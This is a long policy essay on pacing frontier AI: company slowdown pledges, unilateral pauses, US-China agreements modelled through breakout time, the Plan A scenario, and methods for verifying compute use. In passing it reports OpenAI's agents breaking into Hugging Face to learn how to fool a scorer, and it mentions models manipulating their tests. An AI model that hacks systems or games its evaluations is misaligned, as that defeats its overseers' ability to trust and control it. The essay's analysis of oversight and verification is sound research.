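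Only the first of the three steps in Amodei's plan was unilateral, and it did not slow anything down. It was a commitment to have outside evaluators work inside Anthropic, as supervisors sometimes do inside banks. They would check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trained them. The second step was for companies in democratic countries to agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress. The third was an agreement with authoritarian governments. Amodei listed several versions of it, some more ambitious than others.

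His rivals were unexpectedly receptive. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI both said AI development needed to slow down. Altman called embedded evaluators a "great idea", promised that OpenAI would have them too, and said companies could act on safety without new laws or an antitrust exemption. He still expected progress to remain rapid, only slower than it might have been, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed a coordinated slowdown.

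The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its signatories as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. The companies agreed that developers should:

- monitor their models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and keep models from hacking other systems;
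- have an internal team check that these controls work;
- have an independent outside evaluator check them as well;
- have an independent committee of the board oversee all of this and make sure that the company fixes any problems.

The Accord creates no new legal requirements and sets no limit on the speed of development, though it mentions that laws or regulations might one day make sense. President Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei described the Accord as only "a start", while the White House adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. The outside evaluators could still matter for restraint, because a rival is more likely to believe a promise that outsiders have checked.

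### What the companies did next

Anthropic went further two months later. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a federal law and announced some voluntary steps towards it. After training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic would wait 14 days before using it in research to make future models more capable. It had also postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to protect its model weights from theft and to improve alignment, and that no security incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

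Anthropic had also moved over 100 staff to safety work, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). It paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

Six weeks is nearly half of a 93-day lead, so Amodei has some reason to call the delay "very substantial". But ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) cites an estimate by METR, based on internal data and interviews with staff, that Anthropic is improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that pace, Anthropic could stop completely for six weeks and still make about as much progress in a year as it would have made in 92 weeks at the old speed. It also hasn't stopped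 completely, because other research continues.

The 14-day wait sets Anthropic's research back by less than 14 days, because the company can keep using its previous model in the meantime. If a new model made research 20% faster, Anthropic would lose about 2.3 days of progress by waiting 14 days to use it. If the model doubled the speed of research, the company would lose seven days. With the 60 to 90 days that Amodei would like the law to require, it would lose 10 to 15 days in the first case and 30 to 45 in the second.

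OpenAI kept at least part of its promise about evaluators. In November, it announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each will work within an agreed scope and publish independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Altman also postponed the company's stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". Yet OpenAI launched a range of products meant to make AI more independent and persistent on the day of the Accord, and released two new GPT-6.2 models in mid-November.

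Sundar Pichai signed the Accord for Google, but Google has not visibly slowed its releases. The testing firm Artificial Analysis, in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, counted the model Google released on 18 November as its fourth in seven weeks. Frequent releases do not prove that the underlying research has sped up, since a company can divide the same progress into smaller releases. Musk and Zuckerberg committed to checks on their models when they signed the Accord, but they made no commitment about pace.

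So far, others have followed Anthropic's example where doing so required little sacrifice. Its training delay became public on 30 November, too recently to show whether anyone will match it. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, less than two weeks after the company raised $81 billion in its stock market debut. A one-day rise can have many causes, but this one gives no support to the idea that markets will punish any company that slows down.

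### Whether to stop completely

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is almost at a loss for words at how short the 14-day wait is. He had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, and accused Amodei of proposing to slow down only to 50. He now thinks 85 would have been fairer. If six more generations of models separate us from an AI that nobody can stop, and progress halts during each 14-day wait, humanity gains 84 days. Even that overstates the gain, because Anthropic can keep working with its older models.

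Häggström also objects that Amodei wants longer waits but will not adopt them without a guarantee that competitors will do the same. Häggström thinks that anyone on course to destroy the world has an unconditional duty to delay or prevent it.

Amodei considers a halt both "infeasible and undesirable". He repeats his two reasons for building AI, its benefits and the danger of leaving it to authoritarian states, and adds that he believes it can be built safely. If Anthropic ever came to think otherwise, he writes, it would stop. He also argues that developers can change the odds of disaster by how they build AI.

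Häggström and Amodei disagree partly about the danger and partly about what rivals would do. If the danger is as great as Häggström fears, the benefits matter little and being first is no advantage. But if Anthropic stopped and nobody followed, it would delay superintelligence by at most roughly the time its nearest rival needed to catch up. Amodei's case depends on confidence that companies can make superintelligence safe, and Hubinger said in September that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning it.

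The wider debate is called SURA, for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alexander's definition, under which companies and countries should stop even if the race continues without them, and worried employees should resign. Alexander opposes this because it gives up the companies' ability to use a lead well if no joint pause happens. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes a later reply in which Alexander says his first choice is still a pause that everyone agrees to, and his second is a pause among the most safety-minded companies.

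Decker (2026) gives an economic version of Alexander's worry in *Three Points About AI Safety*. He argues that monitoring and delays cost money, and that a company can more easily afford them when it has a lead and some market power. In his view, if the leaders paused, followers would catch up and the whole field would take more risks. This fits Armstrong and colleagues' result that a developer with a narrower lead takes fewer precautions. Mechanize, an AI company, sponsored the post, though Decker says his views are independent of the company.

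Mowshowitz accepts that a joint pause may well fail but doubts that stopping or resigning would hurt the fallback as much as Alexander fears. Someone who leaves a company and explains why can make governments more willing to act and may make the remaining companies more careful. Coxon's resignation from Anthropic is some evidence for this, since the executives' statements in favour of slowing down came within days of it. But those statements also followed a series of alarming incidents, so they can't be attributed to the resignation alone.

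A company can pause development without committing to stop for good. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, suggests that a leading developer stop its frontier training, move its staff to alignment and products, and invite others to join, but resume if they do not. The company could define the pause to suit its own teams, which is much simpler than negotiating a definition with competitors.

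A one-month trial of this kind would use up a third of a three-month lead. If it had a one-in-ten chance of setting off a two-year joint pause, it would bring an expected 2.4 months of further delay, which seems a good trade. But Irving acknowledges that the company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals were really following, and companies are not used to acting on such evidence. A rival could also claim to have paused while continuing in secret.

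### The American renunciation of biological weapons

The United States faced the same choice over biological weapons in 1969. On 25 November, President Richard Nixon announced that the country would give them up and limit its research to defence, whether or not the Soviet Union did the same. By 1973 the United States had destroyed its stockpile.

The decision was less of a sacrifice than it may appear. Nixon's advisers doubted that biological weapons were militarily useful, and the United States had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. They also feared that American research would show poorer states how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. A country that gave up superintelligence would have no comparable substitute if a rival went ahead.

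Nixon also backed a British proposal for a treaty on biological weapons, separate from chemical ones. The Soviet Union accepted this approach in 1971, and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature the following year, with no system of inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its own programme, much of it under Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation with tens of thousands of employees. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted to the programme only in 1992.

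American restraint helped produce a treaty but did not stop the most important rival, the Soviet Union, from pursuing biological weapons. One reason is that the Soviets did not believe the United States had given up its own. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States, recalled in *Biohazard* that Soviet officials had thought Nixon's announcement was a cover story. The United States gained little trust by giving up its weapons because the Soviet Union could not confirm that they were gone.

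The renunciation still ended the risk of an accident in the American weapons programme, and the treaty helped make biological weapons disreputable. Restraint by one AI developer would similarly remove the danger from its own systems. But the Soviet programme never caused a catastrophe abroad, and the United States could survive a rival that cheated. If one developer stopped and another built a superintelligence that escaped control, the one that stopped would suffer along with everyone else.

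### Example, trust and law

Besides causing delay, one developer's restraint can influence other developers. Amodei hopes that good practices will spread through what he calls a "race to the top". When candidates join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in it. This could work well for practices that help a company recruit, but it is less likely to persuade companies to give up months of progress, which is a much bigger sacrifice.

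An earlier example is discouraging. Amodei said at a Council on Foreign Relations event that Anthropic had delayed releasing its first Claude model by about six months because it was unsure how safe the technology was. The commercial race began anyway when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, some months before Claude went on sale. Anthropic's delay may have postponed the race a little, but the company gave up the chance to be first.

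Embedded evaluators deal more directly with the kind of disbelief the Soviet officials showed. If METR can see that Anthropic has postponed its training, OpenAI has more reason to believe it. But a Chinese developer might not trust an American evaluator and would probably want to check for itself.

Legislation would add the most to what restraint can achieve. A company that slows down alone can use only its lead over other American companies, but if a law slowed all of them, they could use the country's lead over China. Besides the longer waiting period, Amodei's proposed law would require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators. It would also block the training or release of models above certain levels of ability unless safety had improved to match. Such a law would spare companies the antitrust problems they could face if they agreed among themselves to slow down.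 The Trump administration has resisted new rules of this kind. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but a bill would still normally need the president's signature.

None of this would do much to share the gains. Amodei presents coordinated pacing as a way to gain time without giving up the companies' commercial advantage or the American lead, so it would leave ownership and power roughly where they are. If a single company stopped completely, its rivals, most of them also American, would probably take its customers and profits. People elsewhere would face somewhat less danger and have a few more months to prepare, but they would still have no claim on the profits and no say in when the pause ended.

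## An agreement between the United States and China

An American law could slow every American developer, but only until China caught up. If China slowed down too, the United States would not have to give up its lead, and the slowdown could last for years.

Two governments might also be enough, for a time, to hold back everyone else. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes American and Chinese companies as "far and away the global leaders" in frontier AI. The two countries have about nine-tenths of the world's AI cluster performance. They would still need help from a few others, above all Taiwan, which makes the leading chips. The arrangement would weaken as powerful models came to need fewer chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a wider coalition led by the United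 States and China.

A pause by the two leading countries would protect people everywhere while it lasted, but it would not settle who decides when it ends or who gets the gains afterwards. In the earlier invented example, insiders should accept a risk of catastrophe up to 20% and outsiders only about 1%. If Americans and Chinese were all insiders, their governments could reasonably agree to go ahead at a risk of 15%. Nearly four-fifths of humanity would have good reason to object but would have no vote. The founder of YouCongress fears this kind of joint monopoly, and a bilateral deal could be the first step towards it.

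### Breakout time

Breakout time is how long a state needs to gain a decisive advantage after breaking an agreement. An agreement between rivals is stable only if each side can detect a breach by the other and respond in less than the breakout time.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two countries pause and that either would need 10 months to break out. If inspectors take five months to notice a breach and the other country takes three more to respond, it acts after eight months, two months before the breakout. A year later, better chips have cut the breakout time to seven months. Although neither country has cheated, an eight-month response would now come a month too late. To make the agreement safe again, inspectors would have to notice a breach in under four months.

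Detection also depends on luck. If inspectors have a 20% chance of finding a breach each month, they have a 79% chance of finding it within the seven months available at first, but only a 59% chance within four months.

The response could be to restart research, impose sanctions or sabotage the rival's data centres, but the rival must believe it will happen.

### Why the time to respond shrinks

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) calculates how this margin changes during a pause. In the model, the follower is six months behind the leader. At full speed, the leader takes 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Compute doubles every six months, and research speed rises with the square root of compute. Several of the figures come from the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that writes detailed scenarios about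 AI, and Gan treats them as illustrations, not estimates.

The follower advances through its own research and by copying the leader, which closes about 11% of the gap each month. If the leader stops, the follower keeps copying but has less left to copy as the gap shrinks. If its own research moves at a steady speed, and *u* is the ratio of copying to own research when the leader stops, the follower needs (1 + *u*) × ln(1 + *u*)/*u* times the original lead to catch up. When copying supplies 80% of the follower's progress, *u* is 4, and a six-month lead gives the leader about 12 months. The earlier formula for copying would give 30 months, because it assumes that copying stops when the leader does.

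A leader can also slow down without stopping. It stays ahead as long as it moves at least as fast as the follower's own research, and matching that pace takes less than 1% of the leader's compute in Gan's example. But the gap narrows, which leaves the leader less time to react to anything the follower does. Some domestic rules increase the risk of catastrophe while a follower races. A required delay before developers use new models in research, similar to the one Amodei wants in law, raises the modeled chance of catastrophe from 80% to 87% because the follower catches up late in the process, when AI is most dangerous.

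If both countries stop improving their AI but continue safety research, the 80% risk falls to 27% with a one-year pause, 7% with two years and 2.3% with three. These figures are based on the assumption that the first country to finish also ends the danger from the other's AI. Without that assumption, the risk is 79% with a two-year pause and 99% with a race.

Compute keeps growing during the pause, so a country that breaks the agreement later has more of it to use. The gap between the two countries' AI stays the same, but the country that is behind could close it faster as the pause goes on, which is what the clock in Gan's title refers to.

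Gan then asks when both countries would pay for enough monitoring to deter cheating. Each country's payoff is 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats and the other fails to react in time, 1 if both race, and 0.6 if it waits while the other races. A country with a 32% chance of getting caught in time can expect 0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1, or about 2.5, from cheating. It could get the same by complying, so a 32% chance is just enough to deter it.

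As the catch-up time shrinks, inspectors have to work faster to keep that chance at 32%. They need a detection rate of 0.383 divided by the catch-up time, where 0.383 is the natural logarithm of (3.2 − 1)/(2.5 − 1). Each country gains 1.5 from an agreement and will not spend more than that on monitoring. At Gan's assumed price, that amount buys a detection rate of 0.056 a month.

| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Detection rate needed (per month) | Would both countries pay? |
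|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.044 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | No |

The agreement stops being worthwhile 18.9 months into the pause, when the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months. Gan also varied the assumptions.

| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
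| Monitoring costs twice as much | It can never start |
| A response takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same, verified safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | It can never start |

Safety research helps sustain an agreement by making it more valuable to keep. An agreement is harder to sustain when the follower has as much compute as the leader, because the follower no longer depends on copying and so doesn't slow down as it catches up. This would be a problem if China builds more data centres, though cheaper monitoring would help. If monitoring cost half as much, even a follower with the leader's compute could join an agreement that lasted for a while.

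The dates mean little because Gan had no evidence on which to base the payoffs. The direction of each effect is more useful. The example also exposes a weakness in that, even if a 32% chance of detection is enough to deter cheating, a country that cheats anyway will succeed 68% of the time. To cut that to 10% at the start of the pause, the two countries would need about three and a half times as much monitoring as they would be willing to pay for.

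The threat to restart the race after a breach also has to be believable. The payoffs above assume that a race is less dangerous than the rest of the model does. When Gan uses the 80% risk from a race, the leader would rather keep waiting than restart the race after a breach. The follower can predict this, so no amount of monitoring deters it. After about six months of safety research, a race becomes safe enough for the threat to work, but the agreement then holds only until month 10.4. Anyone who thinks a race means almost certain disaster therefore needs some other way to punish a breach. A much lower risk does not help either, because the countries then gain too little from cooperating to pay for the inspectors.

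### Plan A

The AI Futures Project published the most detailed proposal for a deal, called Plan A, in July 2026. Its announcement, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, presents the plan as a recommendation and not a prediction. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments had not stepped in. They delay it by a decade:

- In 2029, the two countries agree not to race.
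- In the early 2030s, they move their AI chips into data centres that both can inspect. They let companies train more capable models, under a ceiling that both countries raise at the same time.
- In 2035, they pause at the level of top human experts and use those AIs to work on alignment.
- In 2040, once they are confident that the AIs are aligned, they allow development to go on to superintelligence.

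*Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), by Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, explains how the deal is supposed to work without the two governments trusting each other. They would jointly control the supply of new chips, which only a few companies design and a few factories make. They would trace existing chips through sales records and by looking for data centres that use as much electricity as a city, which the planners estimate would find 98.5% of them. Each country would then send auditors to the other's data centres and chip factories.

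The plan aims for a temporary pause, in the expectation that any deal will eventually fall apart. Russia suspended the New START nuclear treaty in 2023 after its invasion of Ukraine, and the treaty expired in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. During a pause, either country could use the hidden 1.5% of chips to train a military AI, and ordinary computers would be getting closer to the computing power a dangerous AI needs.

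China would have a reason to sign beyond safety, because it is behind and a common ceiling would let it catch up with the United States. In Gan's model, the follower lacks this incentive because a pause freezes the gap. If the leader expects 60% of the control over the outcome of a race instead of half, the follower gains so little from pausing that the agreement lasts only 2.9 months. Plan A is better for China than such a pause, but it would require the United States to give up its lead. The scenario deals with this by assuming that American leaders make only good choices.

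Other countries would join later as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". In return for following the rules, they would get data centres on their territory, access to the AIs and a share of the wealth. That would do much to spread the gains, but Astral Codex Ten calls it "a nice gesture" that is not strictly necessary. If the benefits are only a gesture, these countries could lose them once the two leaders no longer wanted to share.

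Gan offers the clock as a test that Plan A must pass, but doesn't say whether it does. A five-year pause is more than three times as long as the 18.9 months in the main example. But everyone in Plan A may use the most capable permitted AIs, so a secret project would have to go well beyond that level to gain anything, with very few chips.

Gan's assumptions allow a rough calculation of how long that would take. Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of compute, so a project with 1.5% of the chips would work at about 12% of full speed. Suppose a decisive lead requires as much progress as a full-speed project would make in its first 12 months. If the hidden project's compute doubled every six months, like everyone else's, it would gain that lead in a little over three years, before the pause ended. If it could get no new chips, it would need nearly 12 years, close to the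 planners' own estimate of more than a decade. This suggests that guarding the chip factories matters even more than finding every old chip.

The calculation leaves out better algorithms. Plan A regulates large data centres but leaves research ideas open to everyone, and some critics expect researchers to find a training method that needs far fewer chips. The planners reply that public research removes much of the reward for racing to find one, since no company could keep it secret. They would also steer developers towards progress that depends on larger training runs, which inspectors can see.

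### What inspectors could check

Verification has to establish where the chips are and how they are being used. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) reviewed most of the methods in the table, and engineers have since worked on network taps in particular.

| Method | What it shows | What it can miss | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images, power use, customs records | Large data centres and shipments of chips | Small sites, and what the chips are doing | Available now |
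| Inspectors and cameras in data centres | Whether declared chips stay where they are | Chips that nobody declared | Available now, if governments allow access |
| Location checks built into chips | Roughly where each chip is | Chips whose secret key someone has extracted | Needs more secure chips |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | That the groups cannot easily join one large training run | Training that needs little communication | Needs small changes to existing equipment |
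| Network taps and repeated calculations | Whether the work matches the operator's records | Work done somewhere else | Engineers are planning small tests |
| Secure processors attached to chips | What a chip has in its memory and what it connects to | Tampering by a skilled government | Needs development |
| Joint tests of models | Whether a model has a particular ability | Abilities that the tests fail to bring out | Simple versions may be possible soon |
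| Whistleblowers and interviews | Almost anything an insider knows | Whatever insiders are afraid to report | Available now |

Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, because chips come from so few factories and because many small sites can work together on one training run. But it may be too late to track some of the chips from the factory. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's compute, though the number could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million. On the middle estimate, the 1.5% that Plan A expects to miss would be about 30,000 chips, far smaller than the uncertainty about how many were smuggled. Inspectors with China's permission would do much better than outsiders working from court records and news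 reports, and many smuggled chips are presumably in large data centres that China could declare. Still, sales records are least reliable for smuggled chips.

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to check what the chips are being used for without learning the operator's secrets. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting taps on every cable that carries data into or out of a data centre. The taps compute a hash of the traffic, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data but does not reveal what the data are. Inspectors keep the hashes while the operator keeps the data. Inspectors can later ask for any part of the data and check it against the hash, so the operator cannot pass off false records as the original traffic.

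Inspectors would then repeat some of the recorded work to check that it gives the recorded result. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* suggests doing this on several different trusted computers, in case one has a hidden flaw, and wiping the chips' memory to make evasion harder. If inspectors check a random 1% of the records and 500 are false, they have a 99% chance of finding at least one false record. With 50 false records, the chance falls to 39%. A large forbidden training run would therefore be hard to hide by falsifying records, but a small experiment might go unnoticed.

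The cost looks modest. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya estimates that tapping the much heavier traffic inside a data centre would cost 0.2% to 1.5% of what the centre costs to build. These taps would probably have to sample the traffic, because recording all of it would be too difficult. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, about Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which he leads, gives a similar figure of 0.1% to 1%. With the world spending almost $1 trillion on AI computing clusters in 2026, that would be $1 billion to $10 billion a year. These estimates are among the more hopeful numbers in the debate, because Gan finds that cheap monitoring can make the difference between a long agreement and none.

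Most of the technology is not ready. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought that the vast majority of methods needed years of research, though inspectors with enough physical access could often do without those methods. Astral Codex Ten expects the monitoring equipment for Plan A to take one or two years. Work on the network taps is at an earlier stage than that estimate might suggest. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* invites readers to find flaws in the design on paper before anyone attacks it in a laboratory. In *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, Cankaya reports that engineers are still planning small demonstrations with off-the-shelf parts.

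Secure hardware is harder, because the party trying to tamper with it would be a government with excellent engineers and the chips in its own buildings. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists resisting such tampering and protecting the chip owner's secrets among the unsolved problems.

There has been more progress on letting organisations check one another's data without exposing it. Lawfare describes a demonstration by Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the non-profit OpenMined. All sides inspected a piece of code and then ran it on private data from several organisations, none of which had to show its data to the others. But these partners wanted the test to work, which may not be true of two rival governments.

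If the United States and China signed an agreement tomorrow, they would have to verify it mainly by sending people into data centres to count chips. An agreement in 2029, as in Plan A, would leave time to develop better methods, but only if somebody starts work on them well before the governments agree.

### What the two countries could agree on

Amodei has considered several agreements with authoritarian governments. The easiest is a ban on narrow dangerous uses of AI, and the most ambitious is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Breakout time helps explain why the more ambitious agreements are so much harder.

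Neither government wants anyone to make biological weapons with AI, so both would give up little by agreeing to ban it. A country that broke the ban would be doing something terrible, but it would not gain a lasting lead in AI, so the agreement could last even if violations took a long time to detect.

Limits on physical resources would require more of the two countries. Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* proposes that they cap the capacity of new data centres, measured in gigawatts. Inspectors could check this fairly easily, since data centres of that size are hard to hide. A cap would also slow Gan's clock, which advances as compute grows, although more efficient chips would still advance it. But the cap would reduce economic growth in both countries as well as risk, and developers could still use their existing chips for any research they liked.

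Enforcing a speed limit on recursive self-improvement would require inspecting that research. The same chips serve customers, test models and help design their successors, so inspectors would have to tell these uses apart inside the companies' most secret projects. Breaking the limit could also speed up a country's own research, so the breach that is hardest to detect would also leave the least time to respond.

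In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Shlomit Wagman (2026), a Harvard Kennedy School fellow who used to run Israel's authority against money laundering, argues that the two countries should agree in advance on warning signs rather than negotiate a speed. Wagman expects no agreement soon on surveillance, censorship or military AI, but argues that neither country gains from losing control of its own systems. The warning signs could include AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research, models getting better at manipulating their tests, or unusual jumps in chip use. If the signs showed that danger was approaching faster than the safeguards, both countries would slow down or pause particular kinds of work.

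Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible, but argues that cheating only has to be likely enough to be detected, and harmful enough to the cheater, that complying is the better choice. Gan's model supports this claim about incentives, but the level of monitoring that makes complying the better choice would still let most attempts at cheating succeed, so the agreement might provide little safety.

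Governments could also disagree about the warning signs. Scher and Thiergart say the science of testing models is still in its early stages, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to learn how to fool a scorer. A government that wanted to carry on could always argue that a worrying result came from a flaw in the test.

Sceptics' deeper objection is that inspection can itself be dangerous. Gan cites the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because a country that opens up enough to reassure a rival can endanger its own security. Inspectors who learn how a data centre works also learn how to steal from it or attack it. Gan counts only the money and effort that monitoring takes, not this risk, so the true cost could be much higher, and doubling the cost in the model is enough to prevent any agreement. Hashes and taps are meant to avoid this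 problem by showing a rival as little as possible, but they do not hide the data centre's location.

The politics may be harder than the engineering. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement doubted that politicians would see AI and China as a single problem, as Plan A requires, and thought that a government convinced of the danger would take over the AI companies before making a deal with China. Semafor reports that people who want faster AI development have also criticised the plan, because they reject the idea that superintelligence will inevitably destroy humanity. Kokotajlo answers that "we're not exactly de-growthers", and that people must avoid the risks to enjoy the benefits.

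### What the two governments have done

Some of the pressure for talks came from inside the AI companies. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing automated AI research. It did not yet ask for a slowdown. By September, concern about catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the agenda for the two presidents' meeting, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026).

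That summit in Washington produced a hotline for AI incidents, a practical step that could stop one country from mistaking an accident for an attack. Its value depends on how quickly a government learns what has happened. In the week before OpenAI connected the Hugging Face break-in to its own model, an American official would have had nothing to tell Beijing. A hotline also doesn't limit what anyone may build.

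The November meeting in Shenzhen added the phrase "joint guardrails", which could mean anything from a shared list of worries to inspectors in data centres and commits neither country to any of it. *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's main journal of theory, has also published an article on an intelligence explosion. The article is some evidence that Chinese officials have heard of the danger, but it doesn't commit China to an agreement. Trump has rejected any international scheme to govern AI, though that might not rule out a deal with one rival.

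The two governments could prepare a good deal before they agree to slow down. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends using the governments' AI dialogue to write joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI's abilities and to prepare methods of verification. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) suggested before the September talks that the two countries agree on how to define urgent safety concerns and share some research. If they tested taps and inspections on a few ordinary data centres now, they would learn what monitoring costs, a number Gan had to make up.

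## A coalition that leaves some countries outside

If the United States and China both stopped development, developers elsewhere could continue, and one of them would eventually catch up. Scher and colleagues guess that this would take a couple of years, compared with about six months for a Chinese company if the United States paused alone. The two countries could gain more time by getting others to stop, but they might not need every country to join. A partial coalition is a group of states that restrict development together while other states, called non-parties, stay outside.

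Such a coalition lasts only if its members do better inside it than outside. Economists have studied this problem for decades, mostly in pollution treaties.

### Why voluntary coalitions stay small

No court can force a sovereign state to keep its promises, so a treaty survives only while states want to keep it. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) asked how much such treaties could achieve. Such a treaty is stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. In *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation*, Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues (2026) trace these two conditions to a 1983 study of price-fixing cartels, in which each company is tempted to let the others hold back production.

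FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, illustrates Barrett's model with ten identical countries that share a pollution problem. Each country's net benefit is *wQ* − *cq*²/2, where *Q* is the total pollution removed, *q* is the amount that country removes, and *w* and *c* set the size of the benefit and the cost. With *w* at 10 and *c* at 0.25, a country acting alone removes *w*/*c*, or 40 units. Members of a treaty also count the benefit to one another, so each of *k* members removes *k* times as much.

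| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | World total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 3,800 | 38,000 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 4,600 | 44,800 |
| 3 | 4,600 | 6,200 | 57,200 |
| 4 | 5,600 | 8,600 | 74,000 |
| 9 | 16,600 | 32,600 | 182,000 |
| 10 | 20,000 | – | 200,000 |

Only three of the ten countries join the treaty. If one of them left, it would get 4,600 as an outsider, no more than it gets as a member. If a fourth joined, its benefit would fall from 6,200 to 5,600. All ten would be far better off in a treaty together, but any one of them could then raise its benefit from 20,000 to 32,600 by leaving. A member stays only if *k*² − 4*k* + 3 is zero or less, where *k* is the number of members. This rules out more than three members, however many countries there are and whatever the costs and benefits.

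Under other assumptions a treaty can attract more members, but a large treaty forms only if the countries would have cut pollution nearly as much without it. The only way members can punish a country for leaving is to cut less pollution themselves, and in a large group one departure hardly changes how much they want to cut. Barrett (1999) similarly found that a self-enforcing treaty of about 200 countries could hold only if the gains from cooperation were small.

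A coalition of the few states able to build superintelligence has an advantage over a pollution treaty. Each country's pollution cuts add to everyone else's, so a country that leaves the treaty still benefits from the others' cuts. If a capable state left a coalition on superintelligence and started racing, the others would probably race too, and the state that left would lose the safety it had hoped to enjoy without holding back itself. That is a much harsher punishment than any in Barrett's model, but it deters only a government that would rather see everyone stop than race, as in the assurance game.

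States that could not build superintelligence are more like ordinary free riders, because they would be safer whether or not they helped to pay for inspectors and intelligence gathering. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher and colleagues work, expects small countries to hesitate over these costs. Their absence would matter less than one would expect from the number of missing signatures. Grabisch and colleagues describe research in which large coalitions form only if they include countries that contribute little, so the extra signatures do not reduce pollution much. Similarly, a hundred countries with no advanced data centres could sign a ban on superintelligence and barely reduce the risk.

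### Making it costly to stay outside

Grabisch and colleagues found in their model that a coalition can grow if members face a charge for leaving. In the ten-country example, a charge of 600 would keep a fourth member in the treaty, but keeping all ten would require a charge of 12,600.

In *Climate Clubs*, Nordhaus (2015) proposed a club of countries that would agree on a minimum price for carbon dioxide emissions and put the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members. Members could then punish outsiders without polluting more themselves. Small tariffs also tend to benefit the country that imposes them, so members would have a reason to carry out the threat.

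Nordhaus tested the idea on a model of the world economy with 15 regions. Without a tariff on outsiders, no region joined. In one example, the carbon price was $25 a ton and the other rich countries were already members. Joining would leave the United States $8.2 billion a year worse off without a tariff, and $44.1 billion a year better off with a 4% tariff. At that carbon price, a 3% tariff was enough to achieve all the potential gains from cooperation, and at $50 a ton, a 5% tariff achieved nearly all of them.

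At $100 a ton the club mostly failed. Cutting emissions became so expensive that many regions preferred to pay the tariff, and even a 10% tariff did not bring everyone in. Because few countries joined, few imposed the tariff, so staying out cost less. Nordhaus assumed that outsiders would not retaliate, which is optimistic.

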